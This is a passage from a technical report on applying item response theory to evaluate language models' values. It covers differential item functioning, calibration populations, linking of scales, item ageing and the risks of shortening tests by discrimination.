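Dhar and colleagues' DIF test flagged 45% of the MMLU items in science and mathematics, the highest share of any subject area, and 24% in the humanities, the lowest. The rank order of difficulties agreed better across languages in the scientific subjects than in the others, and they conclude that scientific items are more stable. However, a wide spread of difficulties can keep the ranking stable even when the difficulty of individual items changes a lot. Anyone shortening a value test should test every translated item, including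 those that seem culturally neutral.

The models all had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and each item had a correct answer. Value items could be more stable, since a model needs no calculation to answer them, or less stable, since their meaning depends more on tone. Apparently no one has compared the discriminations of value items in two languages.

### Value items in Russian and Chinese

The closest evidence for values comes from GYROval, a benchmark of cultural values by Didenko and colleagues. It has 224 forced choices between two legitimate actions. Half measure a preference for emancipation over obedience, and half measure a preference for secular over sacred values. These are the two dimensions of the Inglehart–Welzel map of world cultures. A model's score is the share of its answers on the emancipative or secular side. Twenty models answered the items in English, and eleven of them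 also answered a Russian translation.

The models' average scores differed little between English and Russian. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical shift was 0.029 on the emancipative axis and 0.036 on the secular one. The English and Russian rankings of the eleven models correlated at 0.90 on the emancipative axis and 0.79 on the secular one. Ten of the eleven scored slightly more emancipative in Russian. None of the 22 comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing when each scenario counted as one observation. Eleven did when every repeated response counted separately, but that method treats 30 near-identical answers to one scenario as 30 pieces of evidence.

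A small average shift doesn't mean that individual items are stable, because items can move in opposite directions. The secular score of DeepSeek v3.2 rose by 0.071, the largest change in the study and equivalent to about eight of the 112 items. Eight changes in the same direction would have given a p value below 0.01 in the scenario-level test, but the test found no significant difference, so some answers must have moved the other way. If every change was a complete flip, at least 14 answers changed, 11 or more towards the secular side and three or more away from it. The published analysis doesn't include a DIF test of individual items, so the number that shifted is unknown for most models.

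These results may also depend on the question format. An earlier study by the same group used short questions based on another theory of culture, and differences between languages within one model often exceeded differences between models. Didenko and colleagues attribute GYROval's greater stability to its detailed scenarios, but the theory and the models also changed between the two studies.

In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models matched Chinese and English versions of 157 items from seven questionnaires, five times in each language. The questionnaires cover personality, moral foundations, utilitarian judgement and attitudes to social hierarchy. For each item, the researchers subtracted a model's English answer from its Chinese one, and they used McNemar-type tests to test for an effect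 of language on whether the model answered at all.

In Chinese, the models gave more weight to purity, loyalty and authority and less to fairness. The shifts occurred mainly in a subset of the items and differed between models, so applying the same correction to every Chinese score would not remove them. Shao and colleagues state that this is not a conventional DIF analysis, because they did not match the answers on an underlying trait. A change in the item on loyalty to one's country could therefore reflect its translation or a general change in how the model ranks loyalty in Chinese. The item tests also pool five repetitions from each of nine models, which gives 45 pairs but only nine independent respondents.

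Missing answers also complicate the comparison. After up to five attempts, models gave no usable answer to 17.2% of the items in English and 9.5% in Chinese. For Kimi-K2, the figures were 34.1% and 6.5%. The score comparison can use only items that a model answered in both languages, so it leaves out at least a third of them for Kimi-K2. The scores therefore will not show DIF that occurs when a model declines an item in English because the item assumes the model has a body or a family.

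### Roles, topics and the user's politics

The model's role in a scenario affected GYROval scores much more than the language did. Averaged over all 20 models, the share of emancipative or secular choices was 0.57 when the model acted as an agent, 0.62 when it chose on someone's behalf, 0.67 when it gave advice and 0.80 when it judged someone else's behaviour. The topic mattered nearly as much, as the share ranged from 0.55 for scientific scenarios to 0.76 for family ones. Both ranges exceed 20% of the scale, so a model's score means little unless the reader knows which roles and topics the test contains.

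Didenko and colleagues conclude that these changes alter the models' scores but largely preserve their ranking. This holds better at the ends of the ranking than in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both axes, but T-Lite, a Russian model, ranked 19th in one role and 4th in another on the emancipative axis. The average correlation between the rankings for different roles was 0.65 on that axis and 0.35 on the secular one. Perfectly stable models would have reached only about 0.80 and 0.56, because each role has its own items, and changing the items always changes the ranking somewhat.

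Each GYROval scenario belongs to a single role, so the benchmark cannot show that a role changes how an item works. Role did affect some models' scores much more than others. On the emancipative axis, the gap between a model's highest and lowest role was 0.07 for DeepSeek v3.2 and 0.46 for GigaChat 2 Max. Some of this variation is noise, since each role has only 28 items. If every model had scored lower as an agent by the same amount, the agent scenarios might just have had higher locations, which would be harmless. To test for DIF, a builder would need to write each scenario in all four roles and check whether the same items shift for models with the same θ.

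*Framing the Narrative* comes closer to this design. It tested ten models on ten contested political topics, using matched versions that differed only in vocabulary, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". On average, the wording moved answers 0.74 points on a five-point scale towards the side that uses it. It reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of the pairs for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed ones. A smaller shift is enough to reverse an answer that starts near the midpoint, so these percentages don't prove that open-weight models are more sensitive to wording. If they are, an item with loaded vocabulary would measure that sensitivity along with a model's politics, and the choice of words would affect some families' scores more than others'.

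The same study also added a short biography of the user without changing the questions. Every model with enough usable answers moved in the liberal direction for liberal users and in the conservative direction for conservative users. The user's stated ideology had a larger effect than race, gender, age or education. This kind of shift is the hardest to classify because it may affect nearly all the political items at once. If they all move by the same amount, researchers cannot tell from the data whether the items have changed or the model has adopted a different position for this user. A test builder can avoid the problem by leaving the biography out of the calibration. Someone who wants to know how a model treats conservative users needs to test it with and without the biography, and should report the two scores separately.

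### Developers and model families

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* tested HarmBench's harmful requests for DIF between developers. It compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models, after sorting them into three bands by their estimated tendency to refuse. To account for the many tests, the researchers simulated 5,000 response matrices without DIF and recorded the largest statistic from each. They flagged an item only if its statistic exceeded nearly all of these.

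A handful of items passed this threshold, meaning that models from the two developers with the same overall refusal level answered them differently. Most of the flags disappeared when the researchers matched the models on refusals of the relevant kind of request instead of the total score. For example, suppose two models refuse equally often overall, but one is stricter about copyright and the other about cybercrime. The copyright items appear to work differently for the two models when they are matched on the total score, but not when they are matched on copyright refusals alone. The apparent DIF arises because the total score combines two traits, strictness about copyright and strictness about cybercrime.

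The audit's dimensionality results support this explanation. On held-out answers, a one-trait 2PL had a log-loss of 0.470 (lower is better). A model with separate traits for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context and copyright requests reached 0.258, and one with seven traits for HarmBench's subject areas reached 0.255. However, a one-trait model with a guessing parameter reached 0.322, so more than two thirds of the improvement over the 2PL did not require a second trait.

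The small number of flagged items is weak evidence that the other items are fair. With groups of 21 and 11 models, the standard error of an item's log odds ratio is at least 0.74. A shift as large as the roofer item's (a log odds ratio of 1.5) has at best an even chance of reaching significance at the 5% level, and very little chance after correction for testing 398 items.

A DIF test needs groups that the analyst has named in advance. A model-item interaction map can reveal groups that nobody thought of. The latent space model in *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* subtracts the distance between the model's position z and the item's position w from the sum of θ and the item's easiness β:

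log(P / (1 − P)) = θ + β − ‖z − w‖

If θ + β = 1, a model at a distance of 0.5 from the item succeeds with probability 0.62, and a model at a distance of 2 succeeds with probability 0.27. The directions on the map have no meaning in themselves, so the analyst looks at which items lie near which models. If most of one developer's models are close to the same twenty items, those items are worth testing for DIF.

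The study mapped 1,348 models and 5,761 reasoning questions, and the clusters often had little to do with the questions' subject. The navigation questions split by correct answer into a group of 145 "No" items and a group of 105 "Yes" items. Two variants of Mistral 7B got almost the same number right on 250 questions about jokes (109 and 113), but one did about 30 percentage points better where the answer was A and the other about 35 points better where it was C. When the researchers removed such answer preferences from the scores, two models whose totals differed by only 14 questions moved hundreds of places in opposite directions in the ranking.

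Preferences for the first or second option could also dominate a map of value items. In GYROval, the emancipative or secular option comes second in 129 of the 141 items for which an automatic check could identify it, and the main run never swapped the order. If one model family favours the second option, it will appear more emancipative and more secular on nearly every item. No DIF test will detect this, because the anchor items have the same bias. The test would instead flag the few items with the opposite order.

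### Dropping or keeping a flagged item

A significant DIF test indicates that an item works differently between versions, but not why. The first step is to compare the wording of the two versions, check the keying and option order, and look for refusals. If the item was mistranslated, the builder has to retranslate it and collect new answers, because the old parameters were estimated from answers to the old wording.

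If no defect turns up, what to do with the flagged item depends on the test's purpose. A builder who compares models only in Russian can ignore the English parameters and keep any item that works well in Russian. A builder who needs comparable scores across languages can give the flagged item separate parameters in each language and use the anchors to link the two scales. The item then still helps to estimate θ, and the test keeps its full coverage. This requires more models than dropping the item does, because each separate parameter has to be estimated from answers in only one language.

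Shifts in individual items can also add up in the total score. Suppose five items in a 25-item test shift as the roofer item does. A model at θ = 0.5 then loses 1.8 points in Russian, or 7% of the scale, which could easily change its rank. If another five items shift as far in the opposite direction, the total stays almost the same. Shifts are more likely to cancel out in a longer test, so a short test can be seriously biased even when the DIF in the full item pool is harmless. The builder should therefore recalculate the combined shift after selecting the items.

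Sometimes the difference is what the researcher wanted to find. Suppose a model respects a patient's refusal in English but overrides it in Russian, and the result holds with a second translator and a reversed option order. Its Russian-speaking users will get different advice, and removing the item would make the two scores agree without changing that advice. Similarly, if one developer's models are much stricter about copyright than their general strictness predicts, the copyright items give a buyer information that is missing from the overall score, and they should form a separate scale. An automatic rule that drops every flagged item removes these findings along with the translation errors, so a test builder should publish the list of dropped items with the size and direction of each shift.

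## How item parameters depend on the models used for calibration

Calibrating an item on different models can also change its a and b, even when its wording, language and key stay the same. Textbooks, however, present parameter invariance as one of IRT's main advantages, meaning that an item's discrimination and location do not depend on which respondents are in the sample.

Suppose an item has a = 1.5 and b = 0. About half of a group of models centred on θ = 0 will give the counted answer, compared with about three quarters of a group centred on θ = 1. But a model at θ = 1 gives the counted answer with probability 0.82 whichever group it belongs to. Fitting the item's curve to either group's answers should therefore give the same result, just as points from either half of a straight line determine the same line.

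Calibrating an item on two groups of models gives the same parameters only if the 2PL holds for both groups, with one trait and no differential item functioning (DIF). The two calibrations must also share a scale, and each group must include models near the item's location, because models far from it nearly all answer alike. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) objects to IRT because its estimates depend on the population of respondents, and proposes scales that do not. How serious this objection is depends on which condition fails.

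### The effect of scale

Researchers usually give their own calibration models an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so two researchers with different models use different units. If a population has mean μ and standard deviation σ on some common scale, its standardised trait is θ* = (θ − μ)/σ. Putting θ = μ + σθ* into the exponent of the 2PL gives

a(θ − b) = aσ(θ* − (b − μ)/σ)

The standardised discrimination is therefore aσ, and the standardised location is (b − μ)/σ. The table applies these formulas to an item with a = 1.5 and b = 1.

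| Calibration population | Mean | Standard deviation | Reported a | Reported b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Very similar models | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2 |
| Models with deliberate extremes | −0.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

All three rows describe the same curve. A model at θ = 0.6 on the reference scale is at 1.0 on the second and 0.37 on the third, and it gives the counted answer with probability 0.35 on all three.

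Because σ multiplies every item's discrimination a, the ranking of items stays the same, but a fixed cut-off can select different items in different populations. A builder who drops all items with a below 1 would keep this item in two of the populations and discard it in the third. This scaling may partly explain why most items in *Measure what Matters*, whose respondents were personas, had discriminations above 1.

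The spread also changes how precise a test looks. A standard error of 0.32 on the reference scale is 0.8 standard deviations among the very similar models, but only 0.11 in the group that includes extreme models. A test that seems excellent for that group may be nearly useless for choosing between ordinary models.

### When the ranking of items changes

The order of the items depends on what the calibration models mainly disagree about. If the pool contains autonomy and honesty items, a one-trait fit ranks the items higher for whichever trait the models differ in most.

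It also changes if some items' curves differ between the populations, as with DIF by model family. Fitting the wrong curve shape has the same effect even without DIF. For example, the 2PL slope of the compromise statement about helmets depends on where the calibration models fall on the trait scale.

Finally, the item curves can stay the same while the models being tested move to a different range of θ. At θ = 0, an item with a = 2 and b = 0 gives information of 1.0, and one with a = 1 and b = 3 gives 0.05. At θ = 3, the first gives 0.01 and the second 0.25, so their ranking by information reverses though neither item has changed.

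### What the calibration models are a sample of

Researchers do not draw language models at random, and there is no complete list to draw them from. A catalogue of available models gives a small fine-tune the same weight as a system with millions of users. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* combines 6,544 leaderboard entries. It warns that this is not the number of independently developed model families, and that the fit does not identify the ability distribution of all language models.

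Many models have a common origin. Developers release several sizes and versions of one model, and outsiders fine-tune the same base many times. In distillation, a developer trains a model on another model's outputs, so models from different companies may behave similarly. Developers may also train different models on the same web pages and human-written examples.

How much related models distort the item parameters depends on what they share. If they only have similar values of θ, their answers are still independent given θ, and a and b can still be estimated accurately, though the sample covers fewer trait levels than its size suggests. If they also share quirks on particular items, the same quirk is counted many times. Twenty fine-tunes that inherited the same odd answer to a question about euthanasia can change that question's slope in a way that twenty unrelated models with separate quirks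 would not.

Some evidence suggests that models share response patterns that the trait doesn't explain. On questions about government and politics, *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* plotted each model's estimated ability against its average probability of the correct answer. Models derived from Mistral mostly formed a separate band. The bands nearly merged when the researchers weighted the average by discrimination, but this follows from how the 2PL model estimates θ, so it doesn't show that the family difference is harmless.

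A standard formula for clustered samples gives a rough idea of the loss. With n models in families of m, and a correlation of ρ between relatives' answers, the share of counted answers is about as precise as with

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent models. For 100 models in ten families of ten and ρ = 0.5, the result is 18. The true ρ for value items is unknown and probably differs between items.

Related models can still answer differently, however. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared all 8,911 pairs of the 134 models with complete data. In 41 pairs, a 40-item test could not separate the two models by trait level on any of the eight benchmarks, and 24 of those pairs were versions or sizes of one developer's model. Even in these 41 pairs, the two models gave different answers to a median of 1,052 items. Some of the differences are noise, because a model doesn't repeat its own answers exactly.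 The researchers also queried 16 catalogue entries again and found two that apparently ran the same weights under different names, so a list of models may contain duplicates.

The distribution of trait values in the calibration sample matters as well as the sample's size. Standard estimation assumes that these values are normally distributed, but models from a few large families may form separate clusters. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared four estimation methods, including marginal maximum likelihood and variational inference, in 18,000 simulated conditions based on six language model benchmarks. The classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks, while the faster ones could give unreliable item estimates and model rankings when there were few models or their abilities were not normally distributed.

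Adding questions does not make up for a poor sample of models. In the simulations of *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026), adding models improved the estimates of a and b, while adding questions improved the estimates of the models' abilities but generally improved those of a and b very little.

### Repeated runs as false respondents

The quickest way to add rows to a response matrix is to ask the same models again. Wachter and colleagues ran each of their six models 105 times to satisfy a rule of thumb that recommends at least five respondents per item, or 525 for 105 items. Their 630 runs exceed that number, but the rule refers to separate respondents, and the runs came from only six models.

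Consider an item that three of six models endorse in 95% of runs and the other three in 5%. Over 630 runs, the share of endorsements is 0.50. If the runs were independent respondents, the standard error of that share would be 0.02. But if the aim is to describe language models in general, the sample is six shares, three of 0.95 and three of 0.05, and the standard error of their average is 0.20. With 1,000 runs per model, the first standard error drops to 0.006 and the second stays at 0.20. The extra runs describe these six models more precisely but add no information about a seventh.

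The small number of models also limits how well an item's curve can be estimated. If each model has one trait level, 630 runs of six models give only six points along the trait, and the formula determines the rest of the curve. If one model responds unusually to an item, that then affects a sixth of the evidence for the item's slope, and running the same models more times doesn't reduce the effect.

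Repeated runs cause no problems if the analysis treats them as coming from one respondent. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* assigns a single θ to a model with five runs and records its result on each item as the number of counted answers out of five. It also treats all of a model's answers as one block when computing the standard errors for a and b.

Different prompts are only a partial substitute for different models. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* gave 42 models four prompts each. One asked for plain answers, and the other three told the model to answer as a weak, average or strong student of English. The researchers then tested how well item-rest correlations from different sets of these answers predicted the items' discrimination among people. The rank correlation averaged −0.006 when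 the answers came from a single model under all four prompts. It was 0.211 with one randomly chosen prompt for each of the 42 models and 0.231 with all 168 combinations, so nearly all the useful variation came from differences between models.

### Models trained to be extreme

Four of the six models in the political study were versions that Wachter and colleagues had fine-tuned to lean left or right. Including such models helps calibration because it shows which answer belongs to which side. It also provides respondents at trait levels where there may be no ordinary models, so the analyst can estimate item locations there. However, it increases σ, which increases every item's a.

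The selected items may detect the fine-tuning instead of the trait. In the first stage of that study, which measures reluctance to take a position, the two unmodified models declined far more often than any of the fine-tuned ones. An item with high discrimination at this stage therefore separates unmodified models from fine-tuned ones, but it may not separate two unmodified models from each other.

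The second stage, about political stance, has a subtler version of the problem. The researchers based the fine-tuning and the first draft of the test items on the same psychological account of American conservatism, published by Jim Everett in 2013. Items close to the fine-tuning texts may therefore separate the partisan versions especially well. Two ordinary models might differ mainly on a topic the texts never mentioned, and the items on that topic would get a low discrimination parameter (a). Wachter and colleagues call their work a pilot and acknowledge that the tool measures bias relative to the chosen models.

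A cautious test builder could use the extreme models to check the keying, then estimate a and b from unmodified models alone. An item that is steep in both groups is a good candidate for the short test. An item that is steep only when the extreme models are included may be located far from the ordinary models, or it may reflect the fine-tuning texts. Reading the item alongside those texts helps show which explanation is more likely.

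### Language models and people on the same items

The most direct comparison between human and model populations uses reading comprehension questions. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* used 793 multiple-choice questions from Cambridge English exams at four levels, each with a discrimination value from trials with human students. The researchers calculated each item's item-rest correlation over 168 combinations of models and prompts and ranked the items within each level. The human and model-based rankings correlated at 0.231 (95% confidence interval 0.168 to 0.300).

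Changing the unit of the trait leaves ranks unchanged, so it cannot explain such a low figure. Still, the result is not a clean test of parameter invariance, because both statistics are classical correlations rather than 2PL discriminations and therefore depend on how hard an item is for the group. A question that nearly every model answers correctly gets a low item-rest correlation even if its curve is the same for models as for students. The published data also lack the students' individual answers, and measurement noise lowers any correlation of this kind.

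A correlation of 0.231 is weak, but it is close to the 0.246 correlation between discrimination and the items' difficulty for human students, which had to be measured in a human trial. When the researchers flagged the 20% of items with the lowest model-based values, 26% of the flagged items were weak among people, twice the share in the whole set. The researchers consider this good enough for choosing items for human review, but too weak to replace student trials.

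The result depended on which models were in the pool. Sixteen of the 42 models were from Alibaba's Qwen family. Giving all six family groups equal weight lowered the correlation to 0.189, and leaving out one group at a time gave correlations from 0.169 to 0.253.

Language models can also answer more consistently than people. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) compared human answers to a rating-scale questionnaire with answers from personas played by a model. It used infit, a statistic that is about 1 when answers vary around the fitted curve as much as the Rasch model predicts and lower when they vary less. When the item parameters were fixed at their human values, six of the seven items in each subscale had an infit below 0.70 for the personas' answers. No item had an infit that low in 200 datasets simulated from the human model. The personas'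 answers therefore varied less than the human model predicts, as they would if the items had steeper curves for the personas than for people.

Nobody appears to have made such a comparison for value items. If the results carry over, a test builder cannot use discriminations from a human survey to choose questions for language models, or do the reverse. The disagreement does not by itself mean that either calibration is wrong. A test that compares language models should use the items that separate language models, whether or not they separate people.

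### Ageing

Item parameters reflect the models that existed at calibration. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that their short tests may not remain informative for future models, and Wachter and colleagues expect political items to go out of date within a few years as society changes.

One cause is that the models' positions on the trait change. Hofmann and colleagues illustrated this using HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, and a simulated model whose ability rises from −7 to 7 during training. The most informative items were very easy at the start and very difficult at the end. Unlike ability, values have no built-in direction, but a change in training policy can have a similar effect. If developers all taught their models to respect a patient's refusal of treatment, the item about the refused operation would no longer distinguish between them.

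Models can also become more alike. If the standard deviation of the trait shrinks from 1 to 0.4, every standardised a falls to 40% of its old value. The item curves are the same, but the models are harder to tell apart. A builder who refits the pool may wrongly conclude that all the items have deteriorated.

A third possibility is that an item itself changes, for example because it leaked into training data or a news event gave its wording a new meaning. Its curve then differs between old and new models with the same θ. This is DIF by release date, and the remedy is to drop or recalibrate the item.

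*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) adds items to handle shifts in models' trait levels. It calibrates a fixed set of items on a reference panel of models, keeping only questions on which at least one panel model has a success rate between 20% and 80%. If a later model falls outside the panel's range, the set has too few suitable items to locate it. The procedure then generates new items near that model's level and places them on the existing scale.

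### Linking two calibrations

To tell these causes apart, the builder has to express the old and new parameters on one scale, which is called linking. The simplest method uses items that both groups of models have answered. If θ on the old scale equals Aθ* + B on the new one, then

A = SD(old b) / SD(new b)  and  B = mean(old b) − A × mean(new b)

where both averages and both standard deviations are taken over the common items.

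Suppose three common items had locations −1, 0 and 1 in the old calibration and have locations −4, −2 and 0 in the new one. Then A = 0.5 and B = 1, so the new models average 1 on the old scale and have half the spread of the old models. To convert any other new item to the old scale, the builder divides its a by A and replaces its b with Ab + B. For example, a new item with a = 1 and b = 2 has a = 2 and b = 2 on the old scale.

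If the parameter estimates for the common items agree after this conversion, they originally differed because the population of models changed, not the items. An item whose estimates still differ has probably changed. The common items serve as anchors here, so choosing them requires the same caution as choosing anchors for a DIF test.

*Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) uses a more careful version for growing item collections. It finds the A and B that bring the common items' whole curves closest together, giving more weight to items with more answers. It repeats the calculation for many plausible sets of parameters, so that every item's estimates include the uncertainty of the link. It also excludes common items whose estimates have not settled in either calibration.

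Common models can link two sets of items in the same way. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) calibrated large benchmarks in parts and aligned the parts through the models, all of which had answered every item. Human test-takers can rarely answer every item. The method fails if the developer has withdrawn the models or changed them since they answered the first set. A developer can change a model without announcing it or renaming the model.

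To link two calibrations, *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) recommends choosing common systems or items from across the score range and from several model families. The paper examined two versions of a test by METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. For seven systems with scores on both versions, the slope between the logarithmic scores was 1.21, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.02 to 1.39. A constant shift between versions would give a slope of 1. Systems with similar scores could not have revealed this difference.

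### Checks before publishing item parameters

The first check is to leave out a whole model family, repeat the calibration and question selection, and try the short test on the missing family. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models at random, so most of the held-out models probably had relatives among the calibration models. Their results are therefore weaker evidence of how the test would work on a model from a new developer. Hofmann and colleagues used a stricter split, excluding both their six test models and related models from the calibration.

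Removing models also adds noise, which alone can change the selected items. To account for this, the builder can leave out, say, 36 Qwen models, then leave out 36 random models instead, and compare the effects. If the selected items change much more when the Qwen models are left out, the selection depends on that family. Splitting the sample into random halves addresses a different problem, since it can reveal items selected by chance.

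The builder can use the same approach for release years, calibrating older and newer models separately, linking the two sets of parameters and comparing the curves. If 192 models are split evenly across three periods, each calibration has 64 models, so the standard errors of a and b are about 1.7 times those of the full sample. Changes in single items will be visible only if they are large, but a general loss of information at the newest models' trait levels should be easier to see.

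Along with the item parameters, the builder should publish the exact version of each model used for calibration, its developer and base model if known, the date of the queries, the system prompt, and the number of runs. The builder should also state which models were fine-tuned for the calibration and what range of θ the models covered. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues list all their models by developer and provide the individual answers, so others can recalibrate the items after removing a model family or adding newer models.

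## What is lost when items are dropped for low discrimination

Even a sound calibration shows only how well an item separates the calibration models along the fitted trait, not whether the test can do without the item. Selecting items by discrimination can keep those for one trait and drop those for another, and under the 2PL it drops compromise statements. It can also remove whole values from a test. The standard error doesn't reflect this loss, because it describes only how precisely the remaining items measure θ.

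Content validity is the extent to which a test's items cover the whole concept it is meant to measure. To judge it, the test builder must describe the concept's full range and then check that the items sample it fairly. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick (1995) uses the term construct underrepresentation for a test that is too narrow and misses important parts of the concept. The opposite threat is construct-irrelevant variance, where scores also reflect something else, such as a response habit. Messick holds that every assessment suffers from both. Selecting items by discrimination can make both worse. If models differ mainly in how readily they agree, it keeps the items that this habit affects most and drops items about values on which models hardly differ.

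### Ten values in a circle

Schwartz's theory provides a definite list of values to check a test against. It arranges ten values in a circle: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism, which is next to self-direction. Neighbouring values have compatible motives, and opposite values tend to conflict. For example, someone who cares a lot about power will often care less about universalism, the concern for all people and for nature.

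A fictitious pool has four items for each of ten values, all with b = 0. The eight items about achievement and power have a = 2, so each gives information of 1.0 at θ = 0. The other 32 have a = 1 and give 0.25 each. A test builder treats all 40 as measures of one trait and compares several tests. The last column shows how much the achievement and power items count in the estimate of θ, which weights each answer by its item's a.

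| Test | Items | Values covered | Information at θ = 0 | Standard error | Weight of achievement and power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most informative items | 10 | 3 or 4 | 8.5 | 0.34 | 89% |
| One item per value | 10 | 10 | 4.0 | 0.50 | 33% |
| Two items per value | 20 | 10 | 8.0 | 0.35 | 33% |
| All eight steep items, one for each other value | 16 | 10 | 10.0 | 0.32 | 67% |
| Full pool | 40 | 10 | 16.0 | 0.25 | 33% |

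The ten most informative items give a standard error of 0.34 but omit at least six values. Choosing one item per value instead covers the whole circle but raises the standard error to 0.50. Adding ten more items recovers nearly all the lost precision, and each question costs only a fraction of a cent. The 16-item test covers every value with a standard error of 0.32, but two thirds of its weight is on achievement and power, which are neighbours on the circle, so its score still mostly reflects those two values.

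The standard errors also assume that a single trait explains all the answers. If that were true, coverage would hardly matter, because every item would measure the same trait. The circle of values is a reason to doubt this assumption. If it is wrong, the standard error of 0.34 applies to an estimate of something close to ambition.

Some evidence from people suggests that the remaining values can stand in for the missing ones. When building Value Portrait, Han and colleagues looked at items that correlated with two of a person's values at once. The two values were on average 1.59 steps apart on the circle when both correlations had the same sign and 3.54 steps apart when the signs differed, compared with about 2.8 steps for two values picked at random. Dropping benevolence while keeping universalism should therefore lose less information than dropping both.

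There is less reason to hope that a language model's score on a dropped value can be inferred from its other scores. Schwartz's ten values fitted models' free-text answers very poorly in the factor analysis by Ye, Zhang and colleagues. In AdAEM, o3-mini scored near the top on both stimulation and tradition, which are on opposing sides of Schwartz's circle. Until someone shows that models' values follow the circle, we can't use a test without tradition items to draw conclusions about tradition.

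### Why the most consistent test may not be the best

Very high discrimination can harm a test. Jane Loevinger named this the attenuation paradox in 1954. Beyond some point, raising a test's reliability lowers its validity, so the scores become more consistent but follow the trait less closely. *What is The Attenuation Paradox?* (Engelhard, 1993) traces the idea to the 1940s. Gulliksen had pointed out that test scores vary most when half the respondents get zero and the other half get everything right, which is not a useful result. Tucker then considered perfectly reliable items of equal difficulty. Anyone who passes one of them passes them all, so the test can give only two scores.

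The effect is easy to calculate for ten items with b = 0 and a normally distributed trait with a standard deviation of 1.

| Discrimination a of every item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cronbach's α | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Correlation of the total score with θ | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

Reliability keeps rising as discrimination (a) increases, but the score's correlation with θ peaks between a = 2 and a = 3. As a grows without limit, the correlation falls toward 0.80, because the score then shows only which half of the scale a model is in.

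Researchers disputed from the start how much this matters in practice. Lord (1954) objected in *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"* that an ordinary correlation is the wrong measure because the relation between score and trait is curved. He still found the paradox when he used a suitable coefficient, but over a smaller range. *Reactions to the Attenuation Paradox* quotes a researcher who accepted the result but still thought it "safer for the reliabilities to be too high".

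That advice may be reasonable for exam questions, which seldom have very steep curves, but it is riskier for language models. A model at temperature zero answers almost without noise, and a pool of questions written by another language model can contain many near-paraphrases, so estimates of the discrimination parameter *a* may well be extreme. Very steep items are precise only near their locations, so choosing items with locations spread along the scale largely solves the problem.

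However, spreading the items' locations does not broaden their content. The psychologist Lee Cronbach described a trade-off between bandwidth and fidelity, terms he took from communication engineering. With a fixed number of questions, a test can measure a wide range of content roughly or a narrow range precisely. For example, a tradition scale might have room for four items, chosen from a pool that covers religion, family customs, public holidays and dress. In this pool, two items on the same topic correlate at 0.6, and two on different topics at 0.3.

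| | Four items on religion | One item on each topic |
|---|---|---|
| Cronbach's α | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Correlation with what all four topics share | 0.65 | 0.79 |

Someone who selects items by α will choose the religion items and call the result tradition. The broader scale measures tradition better, although its α is below the customary 0.7. It is clearly the better choice if the main goal of scale development is valid measurement of the underlying concept, as Clark and Watson (2019) still hold in *Constructing Validity*.

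Setting a quota of items for each value does not by itself prevent this narrowing. A common way to shorten personality inventories is to keep the items in each scale that correlate best with the scale's total (Yarkoni, 2010). This method keeps every scale but can still reduce each one to its most repetitive questions.

Smith, McCarthy and Anderson (2000), in *On the Sins of Short-Form Development*, criticize the belief that a short form inherits the validity of its parent. They accept short forms but want high standards of evidence for them, and they list two general and nine specific errors that developers make. Their warning also applies to value tests. Even if a 140-item test predicts how a model advises users, its 15 most discriminating items may not, so developers have to check the short form separately.

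The usual check, a correlation between scores on the short and full tests, is also too lenient because the full test contains the short one. Even if forty items were uncorrelated, the total of any ten would have a correlation of 0.5 with the total of all forty. For a fifth of the items, the correlation would be 0.45, the square root of 0.2. The result on BBQ's social bias questions is therefore weaker than it looks, since a random fifth of the items reached a rank correlation of only 0.58 with the whole set. The inflation is small when 25 items stand for several hundred, as in most of the safety benchmarks.

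### Questions that every model answers alike

Consensus items need separate treatment because they can't discriminate while the consensus lasts, whichever models or traits are chosen. In a fictitious item, a nurse with a record of medication errors asks for a reference letter that leaves the errors out, and all 100 models write it. The item can't rank the models, but a hospital would still want to know the result. Other consensus items show that every model meets a minimum standard, as when all 100 urge a user with chest pain to call an ambulance.

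In 1969 the education researchers W. James Popham and T. R. Husek explained why comparing respondents with one another calls for a different test from comparing each respondent with a fixed standard. The first kind, a norm-referenced test, needs items on which respondents differ. The second is a criterion-referenced test. If a whole class has learned to add fractions, a question on fractions no longer separates the pupils, but it still shows that they can do it, so a teacher has no reason to drop it. Item information can help in building both kinds of test, since the builder of a criterion-referenced test can choose the items that are most informative at the pass mark. But it is close to zero for a question that all models answer alike, so it can't be used to decide which minimum standards to keep checking.

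A set of floor items also needs other statistics, because an average hides the failures, which are the results that matter. A model that fails one of 50 such items still scores 98%. The builder should report failures item by item and ask each question many times, since even a rare failure can be serious. If a model gives the approved answer in all 300 independent runs of a question, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. For ranking models, it would be better to use those 300 queries on other questions.

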